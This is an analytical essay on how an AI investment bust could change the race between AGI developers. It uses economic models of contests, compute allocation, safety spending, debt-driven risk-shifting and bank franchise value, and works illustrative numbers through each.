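Gan quantifies how much this gap matters, using a model in which each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability research. More capability research brings the sought-after system sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe.

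Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could occur. A cumulative hazard of H means a disaster risk of 1 − e^(−H), where e is again the mathematical constant and not enmity, so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. The hurdle is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard that persuades a developer to accept another month of delay. A higher hurdle means a faster race. For N identical developers, it is

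Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

Here Π is the prize and B is the continuing stake. (In the model of Han and colleagues, B was the prize.) The discount rate, r, measures how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later, and κ is the contest sensitivity. Lowercase π is the prize's share of everything the developers would own between them if no disaster occurred.

The formula comes from the choice facing a developer that could arrive one month earlier than planned. Arriving earlier gains it r because its payoff comes sooner. It also becomes more likely to win. When the developers are level, a month's head start raises its chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying that increase by the prize and dividing by the Π/N + B that the developer already expects gives a second gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer weighs these two gains against only the danger from its own research, which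 is one Nth of the industry's total. The total reduction in hazard therefore has to be N times the developer's combined gain before it agrees to wait, and that amount is the hurdle.

Under a common rule, all developers slow down together and nobody's chance of winning changes. Their hurdle is just r.

Gan's main example has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize three times the continuing stake, which makes π one half. The hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, with the 7.5 points coming from competition for the prize. A month's delay must therefore lower cumulative hazard by 0.0825 for a developer to accept it, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough under a common rule.

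| Race in Gan's model | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five developers | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers, contest half as sensitive | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three developers, no reward for a head start | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
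| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures are for a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The risk is the same with four developers as with five only because it reaches the upper limit of 95 percent in both cases.

In Gan's model, each developer's computing power stays the same however many developers there are, so a failed company's chips disappear with it. In a real bust, the survivors might buy them. The model also holds the industry's total danger constant for any given research share, regardless of the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth developer doesn't necessarily make the others race harder, though total risk still rises with each developer added, from one up to five.

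Gan also varied the prize. When it falls from three times the continuing stake to equal the stake, developers cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 8.4 percent, and the disaster risk falls from 75 percent to 49 percent. When the prize rises to nine times the stake, the risk is 81 percent. A bust that reduced only the prize could therefore ease this race a great deal.

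### Four kinds of bust

A bust would probably change several things at once. Gan does not model a bust, but changing the inputs of Gan's formula shows how different busts would affect three developers. The results below are new calculations with that formula.

| What the bust does | Prize | Continuing stake | π | Hurdle, % a month | Approximate disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 8.25 | 75% |
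| Halves the prize | 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 5.75 | 53–66% |
| Halves the prize and the stake | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| Halves the stake | 3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 10.75 | 81% |
| Doubles the discount rate | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 9.0 | 79–81% |

The risks are approximate because they come from comparing each hurdle with the nearest hurdles for which Gan gives a risk. In the model, a given hurdle leads to the same pace whatever produced it.

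Removing one of the three developers would lower the hurdle to 5.0, and halving the prize would lower it nearly as much. Halving the stake would raise it. A developer with a smaller business to fall back on loses less in a catastrophe, so it gives more weight to the chance of winning the prize. If the prize and the stake both halve, the two effects cancel.

A bust could be harmful rather than helpful if it also made developers more impatient, raising their discount rate. Gan's rate of 0.25 percent a month is about 3 percent a year, which is low for a risky company, and investors usually demand higher returns when money is scarce. If a bust halved the prize but raised the discount rate to about 13 percent a year, the hurdle would return to 8.25, cancelling the effect of the smaller prize.

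Impatience matters even more if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main example assumes. In Gan's version where the racing developers face a 25 percent risk of disaster, the hurdle is 1.7 percent a month. Halving the prize would lower it only to 1.4 percent, while doubling the discount rate would raise it to about 2.5 percent. If the danger is moderate, then, a bust's effect on the cost of capital matters more than its effect on the prize.

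The benefit also depends on how large the prize was before the bust. Gan can infer only the product of the contest's sensitivity, κ, and the prize, π, from the pace of the race, and so has to assume the size of the prize. If the prize is three times the stake, as Gan assumes, halving it lowers the hurdle from 8.25 to 5.75. If the prize is nine times the stake, and the sensitivity is reduced to keep the initial hurdle at 8.25, halving the prize lowers the hurdle only to 6.75. If the prize is a hundred times the stake, the hurdle falls only to 8.04. As in the model of Han and colleagues, halving a prize that outweighs everything else may not make anyone much more careful. A developer that expects the winner to control a large part of the world economy is in roughly that position.

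Gan's model does not capture some effects of a bust. Developers earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they cannot respond to a shortage of money by turning to products that sell now. Their computing power also grows at a fixed rate, doubling every six months in the main example, although a bust would probably slow it. Slower growth does not seem to make the prize less important. Removing the reward for a head start shrinks the gap in disaster risk between racing and a common rule by 91 percent in the main example, and by 89 percent when computing power takes 20 months to double. The 91 percent figure is at the high end. Removing the reward accounts for only 39 percent of the gap if Gan first makes each developer take account of all the danger from its own research. The average of the two figures is 65 percent.

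### If everything loses value together

In Gan's model, a developer loses in a catastrophe exactly what it would otherwise have owned. If AI companies lose half their value, the gains from speed and the losses from disaster both halve, so the model's outcome doesn't change. There are two reasons to doubt that the gains and losses would shrink equally in reality.

One is that building and releasing a powerful AI system costs money up front. In a model by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost, I. If the system is safe, which has probability a, the first state receives most of its value and the second receives a share S. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Each state wants to go first once the value of AGI exceeds

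I/[a(1 − 2S)].

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the second state gets nothing. The threshold is then 20. If AGI is worth 30, both states rush to deploy it. If a bust halves its value to 15, neither rushes, even though the prize has shrunk in the same proportion for both.

But a much larger fall can make no difference. The threshold excludes the cost of the catastrophe because both states suffer it whichever one deploys. If that cost is 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff for the first state only when AGI is worth more than 120. Between 20 and 120, which Tan calls the suicide region, each state would deploy AGI at an expected loss because it fears the other will deploy first. Both states would therefore still deploy if the value fell from 100 to 30.

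In this model too, giving the loser more works better. If the second state's share rises from nothing to 25 percent, the threshold doubles to 40. If its share rises to 40 percent, the threshold reaches 100. If the two shares are equal, neither state has any reason to go first.

The benefit of a general fall in value may not last, since a bust would probably make deployment cheaper too. Chips and data centres lose value when demand for them collapses, and if I halves along with the value of AGI, the states have the same incentives as before. Developers will also have spent much of the money by the time a system is ready, so that part of the cost no longer discourages deployment. The size of the catastrophe is absent from Tan's formula only because each state assumes that the other will deploy if it does not. If waiting might persuade the other state to wait, the size of the catastrophe matters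 again.

The second reason is that a catastrophe would be just as bad after a fall in share prices. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They use the ratio of the harm from losing control of the AI to the value of winning safely. When this ratio is high enough, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. If the value of winning halves and the harm stays the same, the ratio doubles, so in this model a general fall in value favours caution.

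Roussel and colleagues also find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, two states don't have to consider a catastrophe as harmful for a mutual pause to be stable. They compare a race in which the winner takes everything with one in which its advantage is 70 percent as large. However, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, and a pause is then stable only if they consider a catastrophe very harmful.

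How far this applies to companies depends on whether their leaders care about harm beyond the company's own losses. A state that loses control of a superintelligence loses its people and territory, while a company loses its market value, which a bust has already reduced. Executives who fear for their own lives and everyone else's still have as much to lose after a crash but less to win, so they have more reason to slow down. If executives consider only the company's value, Gan's model describes them better, and in that model a general fall in value changes nothing.

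### When the prize would fall further than the stake

For executives of the second kind, a bust eases the race only if the winner's extra gain falls by a larger percentage than what the losers keep. That could happen if the bust began when investors noticed that customers switch freely between AI models, so that a company that leads for six months earns little more than the one that follows. Developers could no longer hope to dominate the market, but they could all still sell a useful product. The contest sensitivity might fall too, because arriving early would no longer secure lasting customers.

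In the extreme case Gan describes, every developer would publish all its capability findings immediately, so nobody could get ahead and they would all slow to the pace of a common rule. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. It is unclear whether a bust would make them more open. Companies that can no longer hope to dominate have less reason to keep research private, but those short of money may want to protect whatever they can sell.

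The effect of a bust also depends on the kind of company. Google would keep its search and advertising businesses if it lost the race, so its continuing stake does not depend much on what investors think of AI. A bust could greatly reduce what Google hopes to gain from winning while leaving most of that stake intact.

A bust could instead begin with lenders. If banks and bond investors stopped financing data centres, a company that sells only AI could lose much of its present value within months. Its executives might still believe that AGI is coming and that the winner will gain as much as ever. Their stake would then be smaller while the prize, in their view, stayed the same, which is the case that raises the hurdle from 8.25 to 10.75.

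Most real busts would lie in between. If the prize fell by half and the stake by a quarter, Gan's hurdle would be 6.75 percent a month. If the prize fell by a quarter and the stake by half, it would be 9.75 percent. The same bust could affect Google in the first way and a rival that sells only AI in the second, giving Google less reason to race and its rival more. Gan's formula assumes identical developers, so it can't be used to tell which of the two would set the pace.

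## Why less money for each developer could make the race riskier

A developer that runs short of money will usually take longer to build a powerful AI system. It will also have less to spend on safety, and if it cuts safety to protect its speed, the system it eventually builds will be more dangerous. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources, such as money, chips and researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to AGI. If the firm puts more into safety instead, AGI arrives later but is less likely to cause a disaster once it is built.

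### The critical number of firms

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the conditional disaster risk. A firm that owns the whole pool has nobody to beat, so only impatience makes it hurry. With nine equal rivals, a firm has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the danger comes from the winner's AI, the firm's safety work matters only when it wins. Going faster still benefits the firm by raising its chance of winning at its rivals' expense.

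Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from AGI's arrival. Above it, firms expect to lose but race anyway, because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Competitors in Tan's suicide region deploy AGI at an expected loss for much the same reason.

This result depends partly on firms being unable to respond to one another. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes the model as a static race, in which firms choose once how to divide their resources. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms decide when to stop developing. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain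 level of technology. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, it is possible that neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they reduce conditional disaster risk only when there are fewer firms than the critical number. Above that number, they increase it. A bust that cuts every firm's budget should therefore make AGI somewhat safer in a crowded race and more dangerous in a race between a few firms.

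Dziuda advised governments to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A bust might reduce the number of competitors but also leave the remaining ones with less support.

### An illustration with invented numbers

This example is much simpler than a real race and uses invented numbers, but it shows how less money for each developer can either raise or lower risk. Each of n identical firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. The winning firm's AI causes a disaster with probability x/2. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 1 and the other firms get nothing. If there is one, every firm loses 0.5. A firm working alone would take five years on average to finish if it put all its resources into speed, and firms discount payoffs at 10 percent a year.

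Suppose that a firm adds a little speed. That gives it a small extra chance of winning immediately, which is worth 1 − 0.75x to it after allowing for the danger of a disaster. The extra speed also makes its AI more dangerous, at a cost of another 0.75x. And winning ends the race, so the firm gives up U, its expected payoff from carrying on. It stops adding speed when

1 − 1.5x = U, where U = x(1 − x/2 − nx/4)/(ρ + nx).

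Here ρ compares impatience with resources. It is 0.5 at full budgets and doubles each time budgets halve.

With two firms, x is 57 percent and each firm gains 0.22 on average when AGI arrives. With four, x is two thirds and U is zero, so four is the critical number. With five, x is 69 percent and each firm loses 0.04 on average. A firm that withdrew while the other four carried on as before would lose more, 0.17 on average, because it would face the same danger with no chance of winning.

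Less money makes the race longer, so the gains or losses a firm expects from it come later and count for less today. This moves U closer to zero, whether it is positive or negative. With two firms, U is positive, so it falls, and x has to rise to keep the two sides of the equation equal. A firm has less to lose by rushing when its reward is further away. With five firms, U is negative, so it rises, and x falls slightly. Those firms were rushing partly to win before another firm caused a disaster, and that danger is now further away.

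| Firms and budgets | Share spent on speed | Average wait for AGI, years | Conditional disaster risk | Disaster risk within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, full budgets | 69% | 1.4 | 34.6% | 35% |
| Five firms, half budgets | 69% | 2.9 | 34.4% | 33% |
| Two firms that take over all five budgets | 54% | 1.9 | 26.8% | 27% |
| Two firms, full budgets | 57% | 4.4 | 28.3% | 25% |
| Two firms, half budgets | 59% | 8.4 | 29.7% | 21% |
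| Two firms, quarter budgets | 62% | 16.2 | 30.9% | 14% |

A bust can therefore lower the risk by closing firms, then raise it again somewhat by shrinking the survivors' budgets. If it closes three of the five firms, the conditional risk falls from 34.6 to 28.3 percent, for reasons like those in the models that vary the number of teams. Halving the survivors' budgets then reverses about a fifth of that drop, and cutting them to a quarter reverses about two fifths.

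In this example, if three of the five firms drop out, no cut to the remaining firms' budgets is deep enough to cancel the whole benefit of having fewer rivals. But a deep enough cut can cancel it when the race starts with three firms. With all three at full budgets, the conditional risk is 31.5 percent. If one fails and the other two lose nine tenths of their budgets, the risk rises to 32.1 percent.

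As the two surviving developers get poorer, the total risk rises but the risk within a decade falls, as the last two columns of the table show. At quarter budgets, they are more likely than not to go ten years without building AGI, so the risk within a decade falls to 14 percent, even though any AGI they do build will be more dangerous. If they keep going until they succeed, the total risk is 30.9 percent.

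### Which side of the critical number the real race is on

A shortage of money could make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the frontier has more or fewer firms than the critical number, which nobody has measured. In the illustration it equals 2 + 1/D, where D is a firm's loss from a disaster divided by its gain from winning. The critical number is 3 if a firm would lose as much in a disaster as it would gain by winning, and 12 if it would lose a tenth as much. If a firm would lose nothing in a disaster beyond the prize, there is no critical number, and smaller budgets always raise the conditional risk.

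Shareholders who care only about a company's value cannot lose more than that value, which suggests a small D and a high critical number. Executives who think about their own survival may consider the loss much larger, which would lower the critical number. The same five developers could then be below the critical number if D reflects their investors' losses, but above it if D reflects their executives' losses.

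Public statements by the developers do not settle the question either. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. But firms that expect to gain from AGI can also want a slower race. In the illustration, two firms with full budgets both gain from AGI whether they act together or separately, but they would put 31 percent of their resources into speed if they acted together, compared with 57 percent if they chose separately.

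### Cheap chips after a bust

If a bust halves both the surviving developers' budgets and the price of computing power, they can buy as much computing power as before but can't hire as many researchers. In the table, two firms would then be closer to the row for full budgets than to the row for half budgets.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether cheaper computing power makes a race safer. Each developer in their model buys as much as it finds worthwhile at the going price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everybody's total performance. Performance, p, and safety, s, depend on the amounts of computing power spent on each, which are Xₚ and Xₛ:

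p = BXₚ^β and s = AXₛ^α / p^θ.

α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, while A and B set their scale. Safety is the odds that a developer's system causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work.

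If chips become cheaper and a developer doubles both amounts, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so they improve only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition decides the outcome when two identical developers choose their own spending. More expensive computing power makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper computing power makes it safer if θ is less than α/β.

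If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. For a developer that starts with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, doubling both amounts raises that chance to 91.5 percent when θ is 0.5 and lowers it to 88.3 percent when θ is 1.5. So the glut of cheap chips that might follow a bust would lower the risk of disaster if safety problems grow slowly with capability and raise it if they grow quickly.

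There is little evidence about which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how performance scales with computing power far more than how safety does. They cite a 2022 result in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, which would put α/β near 1. But that result came long before AI systems could do much research themselves, and it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to make an AGI safe.

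A bust might also make chips cheaper for only some developers, because only those with cash could buy equipment from bankrupt data-centre companies. In the model, a large enough discount for one developer brings the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller discount can make the race less safe, because the favoured developer also uses its cheap chips to improve performance. The effect of a bust on safety could therefore depend on how much a cash-rich survivor gains from it.

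The good result from a very large discount also requires that developers care about performance only as a way to win. A developer that wants advanced AI as soon as possible, even with no rival, might spend its cheap chips on speed. No developer joins or leaves the race in the model, so it doesn't cover what happens when the bust puts one out of business. Jensen and colleagues checked their findings on many numerical cases but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

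### Whether extra time makes up for less safety work

Someone who hopes for a bust could accept all of this and still welcome the delay. In the illustration, halving the budgets of the two survivors raises the conditional risk from 28.3 to 29.7 percent but adds four years to the average wait for AGI. If people learned enough in that time to reduce the risk by a twentieth, AGI would be no more dangerous than before the cut. The illustration leaves out any such learning, so it understates the case for delay.

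Funding cuts look most favourable if safety improves with time alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the level of capability that safety research can handle rises at a fixed rate, whatever the firms spend. Suppose that rate is 0.6 and the firms' top speed is 1. If a bust halved the firms' top speed to 0.5, safety would eventually overtake them. But if the bust also halved the pace of safety research, to 0.3, the firms would still pull ahead, only more slowly.

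Gan's model falls between these cases, because time and computing power both contribute to safety knowledge. In the main example, half of what developers learn at their 5 percent safety share needs no dedicated computing power and could come, for instance, from studying models they have already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. A year of learning at this rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent, so time is very valuable.

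Suppose a bust halves the computing power available for capability research throughout the period in the example. The finish moves from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is only about four months because developers keep adding chips, so a slower developer has more of them when it reaches the later stages. New calculations with Gan's formulas give the following risks, depending on what happens to safety's share.

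| Capability research | Safety's share of computing power | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| No bust | 5% | 75% |
| Half the computing power | 5% | 66% |
| Half the computing power | 2.5% | 75% |
| Half the computing power | 1% | 82% |
| Half the computing power | None | 92% |

The delay helps as long as developers devote more than about 2.4 percent of their computing power to safety, or roughly half the original share. They could cut that share a little and still end up with a safer system. If they halved it, the four extra months would only just make up for the loss, and if they closed their safety teams, the risk would be far higher than without the bust.

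The 66 percent figure also relies on an assumption that makes a poorer industry look better. In the model, a developer's learning speed depends on the share of its computing power that goes to safety, not the amount, so a developer with half as many chips learns as quickly as before if it keeps the share at 5 percent. If the amount matters instead, halving it would slow learning about as much as halving the share does in the model, and the benefit of the delay would almost disappear. Safety experiments on large models need many chips, which suggests that the amount matters at least somewhat.

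Extra time also helps less if safety research is unproductive. In a related version of the model, Gan reduces how much each month of safety work adds to knowledge. When it adds about 16 percent as much as it did originally, slowing capability research stops reducing the danger. Below that, slowing increases the danger because the added learning doesn't make up for the extra exposure.

Early safety work is worth more than late work because safety knowledge lasts. Gan compares two plans that reduce service to customers by the same amount. Spending a constant 14.8 percent on safety lowers the disaster risk from 75 to 58 percent. Spending 25.8 percent until the developer is three tenths of the way to the final level of capability, and 5 percent after that, lowers it to 52 percent. A bust that removed safety funding early would therefore do more damage than one that removed the same share later.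 A fall in capability research also helps most when it comes early, because it delays every later system while the ones in use are still relatively harmless.

How a bust affects safety's share of spending depends on what companies choose to protect. Serving customers brings in money, so a developer short of cash has a reason to keep serving them and cut elsewhere. Anthropic's accounts, which Gan cites, imply that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. Suppose a company that spent 27 percent on customers had to halve its computing budget but kept spending the same amount on them. The money left for everything else, including capability research and safety, would fall from 73 percent of the original budget to 23 percent, a cut of more than two-thirds.

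## Why the pressure to survive could make the race riskier

A budget cut reduces what a developer can afford, and nearing bankruptcy can also change what its owners want. Because they have little left to lose, they may prefer a gamble to a safer plan that would be worth more overall.

### When a bad gamble suits the owners

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the money they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling explained how this can tempt the owners of an indebted company into risk-shifting, or gambling at their lenders' expense. They compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. This temptation is one reason nobody lends $100 million to a company whose owner has put in $10,000.

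Suppose a developer must choose between a cautious and a rushed release of a new model. The cautious release makes the company worth 8 for certain. The rushed release makes it worth 15 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, for an average of 5.9. If the company had no debts, its owners would choose the cautious release.

Now suppose it owes 6. After a cautious release, it repays its lenders and the owners keep 2. After a rushed release, the owners have a 30 percent chance of keeping 9. Otherwise the lenders take the remaining 2 and the owners get nothing. The owners' average is 2.7, so they prefer to rush. The lenders' average falls from 6 to 3.2. The owners gain 0.7 of the 2.8 the lenders lose, and nobody gets the other 2.1.

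For a debt D between 2 and 8, the owners get 8 − D from the cautious release and an average of 0.3 × (15 − D) from the rushed one. These are equal when D is 5, so the owners prefer to rush when the company owes more than 5.

| Company's debt | Owners get, if cautious | Owners get, if rushed | Lenders get, if cautious | Lenders get, if rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 2.6 |
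| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.7 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.1 | 8 | 3.8 |

Lenders can often anticipate this, and Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders who understand the owners' incentives will charge for the risk. In the example, a company that wanted to borrow 5.5 would have to promise to repay about 13.7, because its lenders would expect it to rush. The owners would then have 5.9 on average, made up of the 5.5 they borrowed and 0.4 left after repayment, compared with the 8 they could have had by committing to caution. Owners therefore have a reason to accept loan conditions that restrict them. But conditions that protected lenders completely would have to cover most of what the company does, and the lenders would almost have to run it. A bank would find it especially hard to judge whether a frontier model was ready for release.

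A bust can give a company's owners a reason to rush a release that they didn't have when the loan was agreed. Suppose that during the boom the company owed 6 and would have been worth 12 after a cautious release or 20 after a successful rushed one. Its owners would have kept 6 by being cautious and an average of 4.2 by rushing, so the loan looked safe. If the bust then cuts the company's values to 8 and 15 but leaves the debt and the odds of success unchanged, the owners do better by rushing, which would leave them an average of 2.7 rather than 2.

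A heavily indebted company may also turn down a profitable project because the benefit would go to its lenders, a result that Jensen and Meckling attribute to the economist Stewart Myers. Suppose that a company owes 10 and is worth 8, and that safety testing would cost its owners 1 and make the company worth 10. The owners would get nothing back, because the full 10 would go to the lenders. But they would be just as unwilling to pay for new chips on the same terms, so such debt could slow the race as well as make it less safe.

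Risk-shifting is also a theory about financial risk, which does not always endanger the public. A struggling developer might gamble on an unproven but harmless consumer product. The theory predicts corner-cutting only if the gamble that might save the company is also the less safe option, as when a developer rushes out a model to win a large contract before its money runs out.

### Developers funded by shares

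A developer funded entirely by selling shares has no lenders to bear its losses. In the example, its shareholders would bear the whole fall from 8 to 5.9, so they should want the cautious release. They might still gain from a gamble whose losses fall on the public.

Suppose a cautious release brings in 8. A rushed one has a 70 percent chance of bringing in 14 and a 30 percent chance of bringing in nothing and doing 20 of harm to outsiders, in which case the courts make the company pay as much of the 20 as it can. The company has no debts and owns other assets worth 10. Caution leaves it with 18. Rushing leaves it with 24 if the release goes well and nothing if it goes wrong, for an average of 16.8, so its owners prefer caution. If a bust cuts its other assets to 4, caution leaves it with 12 and rushing leaves it with an average of 12.6, so its owners prefer to rush. If the release then goes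 wrong, the victims can recover only 4 of the 20.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this gap in compensation could exist. It concludes that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt some AI start-ups and leave victims with only part of what they were owed, while the largest listed companies could probably pay. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion on the stock market, so these conclusions may no longer apply to every developer the paper covered. In a large enough catastrophe, the difference between companies would disappear because none could compensate the victims.

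Developers can also take on something like debt by promising to buy computing power years in advance. Jensen and Meckling distinguish fixed claims, which entitle the holder to a set sum, from residual claims, which entitle the holder to whatever is left after fixed claims are paid. Like a loan, a contract to pay for computing power whether or not the developer needs it gives the seller a fixed claim on the developer.

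Such contracts are most like debt after a bust, because the developer gets computing power in return and its burden is only the difference between the contract price and what the computing power is worth. A developer that has promised to pay 10 for computing power worth 10 is no worse off. If a bust cuts the computing power's market value to 4, the developer in effect has a debt of 6, which in the first example is enough to make its owners rush.

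The pressure also depends on the terms of the developer's computing contracts. A developer that can cancel, postpone or resell its computing power effectively owes less than the contract price. A supplier with no other customers waiting may accept a lower price rather than push the developer into bankruptcy. If the supplier also owns shares in the developer, it bears some of the loss as a creditor when a gamble fails but gains as a shareholder when one succeeds.

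Executives who hold stock options may want to gamble even if their company owes nothing. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a set price. Jensen and Meckling describe shares in an indebted company as a kind of option, because the owners can in effect buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt. So an executive whose options pay only when the company is worth more than 6 has the same incentive to rush as the owner of a company that owes 6. Options granted at the height of a boom could put executives in this position after a bust, unless the company lowered the set price or the executives also owned many ordinary shares.

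A company with no debts can also run out of cash. Suppose investors will fund another year only if the release makes the company worth at least 10, and otherwise it closes and sells its equipment for 1. The cautious release would make the company worth only 8, so it would close and the owners would get 1. The rushed release is worth an average of 5.2 to them. Investors who knew the cautious company would be worth 8 would do better to keep it open, but in a bust they might have no money to spare or might not believe what the company told them.

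### Future profits as a restraint

A company that expects large profits in later years has a reason not to gamble with them. Economists have studied this restraint mostly in banks. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses each period between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors in full and a regulator closes it. The bank then loses its franchise value, which is what its future profits are worth today.

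The bank invests prudently as long as

extra profit from one gamble ≤ chance that the gamble fails × franchise value lost.

In the first example, a developer that owes 6 gains 0.7 by rushing, and the rushed release has a 0.7 probability of failing. If failure would also cost the developer future profits worth F, caution is better when F is more than 1. That threshold rises to 2 with a debt of 7 and to 3 with a debt of 8.

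A bust can therefore make a developer less careful without adding to its debts. F, the present value of its future profits, falls if customers spend less on AI, if a richer competitor seems likely to take them, or if the developer's owners become less willing to wait. Profits of 0.5 a year forever are worth 10 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, but 2 at 25 percent. A developer with a debt of 8 would be cautious at the lower rate and rush at the higher one.

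Developers struggling to survive could start taking more risks suddenly. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, found that a bank can switch abruptly from safe to risky behaviour, and that high interest rates or a lack of market power can cause the switch. If developers behave similarly, their conduct early in a bust would be a poor guide to how they would act later.

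Replacing loans with shares does not always solve the problem. Hellmann and colleagues find that a bank loses more from a failed gamble when more of its owners' money is at stake, which favours prudence. But this money is expensive to raise, so the bank's future profits fall. If the bank cares enough about the future, the fall in profits outweighs the first effect, and requiring more of the owners' money makes gambling more tempting. A developer that had to sell shares cheaply during a bust to repay its loans could face the same trade-off.

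In these examples, the cautious release earns enough to repay the debt. But if the developer owes 9, a cautious release worth 8 leaves it bankrupt, and only a successful gamble can save it. Large future profits then make the gamble more attractive instead of less. The gamble is worth an average of 1.8 to the owners with no future profits and 4.8 with future profits of 10, because the developer can earn those profits only if the gamble succeeds.

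Banking economists call this gambling on resurrection, which Edward Kane documented in 1989. Hellmann and colleagues rule it out in their model by assuming that the regulator immediately closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors. AI developers have no such regulator, although creditors can force an insolvent company into bankruptcy.

Creditors could also remove the reason to gamble by giving the developer more time to repay. If a developer owes 9, has 8 and can expect future profits of 10, its lenders would do better to wait for the remaining 1 than to shut it down. The developer is more likely to gamble when lenders doubt those profits or urgently need their money back, and both are common in a bust.

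The threat of bankruptcy can also make a company more careful. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, stronger competition lowers banks' margins and brings them closer to failure, so they may make safer loans. The banks still become less stable overall, because the lower margins hurt stability more than the safer loans help it. A developer with just enough cash for a year might likewise avoid any release that could lead to a ruinous lawsuit. In all these models, how much risk a company takes depends largely on whether caution is enough to keep it alive.

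### Waiting for a rival to fail

A bust could increase the future profits of developers that survive it, because they would have fewer competitors. Hellmann and colleagues similarly expect a bank's franchise value to rise when fewer banks compete. Higher future profits would give the surviving developers more to lose and so more reason to be careful.

In Perotti and Suarez's model in *Last Bank Standing*, having few competitors now does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it. Banks are more careful when they expect higher profits if a competitor fails. In the 2002 journal version, the authorities encourage solvent banks to take over failed ones, which gives the survivors a larger market share. Each bank then has a reason to stay solvent while the others take risks.

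In the first example, if two developers each owe 6, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Each is cautious only if it expects future profits of more than 1. Those profits are worth 0.8 to a survivor if its rival also survives, and 2 if the rival fails. A cautious rival survives, so the developer can expect only 0.8 and does better to rush. A rival that rushes fails 70 percent of the time, which raises expected future profits to 1.64, so the developer does better to be cautious.

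On this account, a bust would make developers most careful while they still expected a rival to fail. It would have less effect on developers that had already outlasted their rivals or saw no chance of doing so.

This reasoning fits banks better than a race to build powerful AI. A bank that gambles successfully makes money but rarely takes all its competitors' customers, whereas a developer whose rushed release succeeds might win the race and leave its rival with much smaller profits. A careful developer could gain if its rival's gamble fails, but its future is threatened if the gamble succeeds, so it may decide to rush too.

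### How people raced in an experiment

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on whether people match a rival's risks. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online to play as companies competing for technological supremacy. A safe move earned a player 1 unit if the other player also chose safe and 0.6 if the other chose unsafe. An unsafe move earned 2.4 or 2 units respectively, which was 1.4 more in either case, and also moved the player further ahead in the race. Every round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

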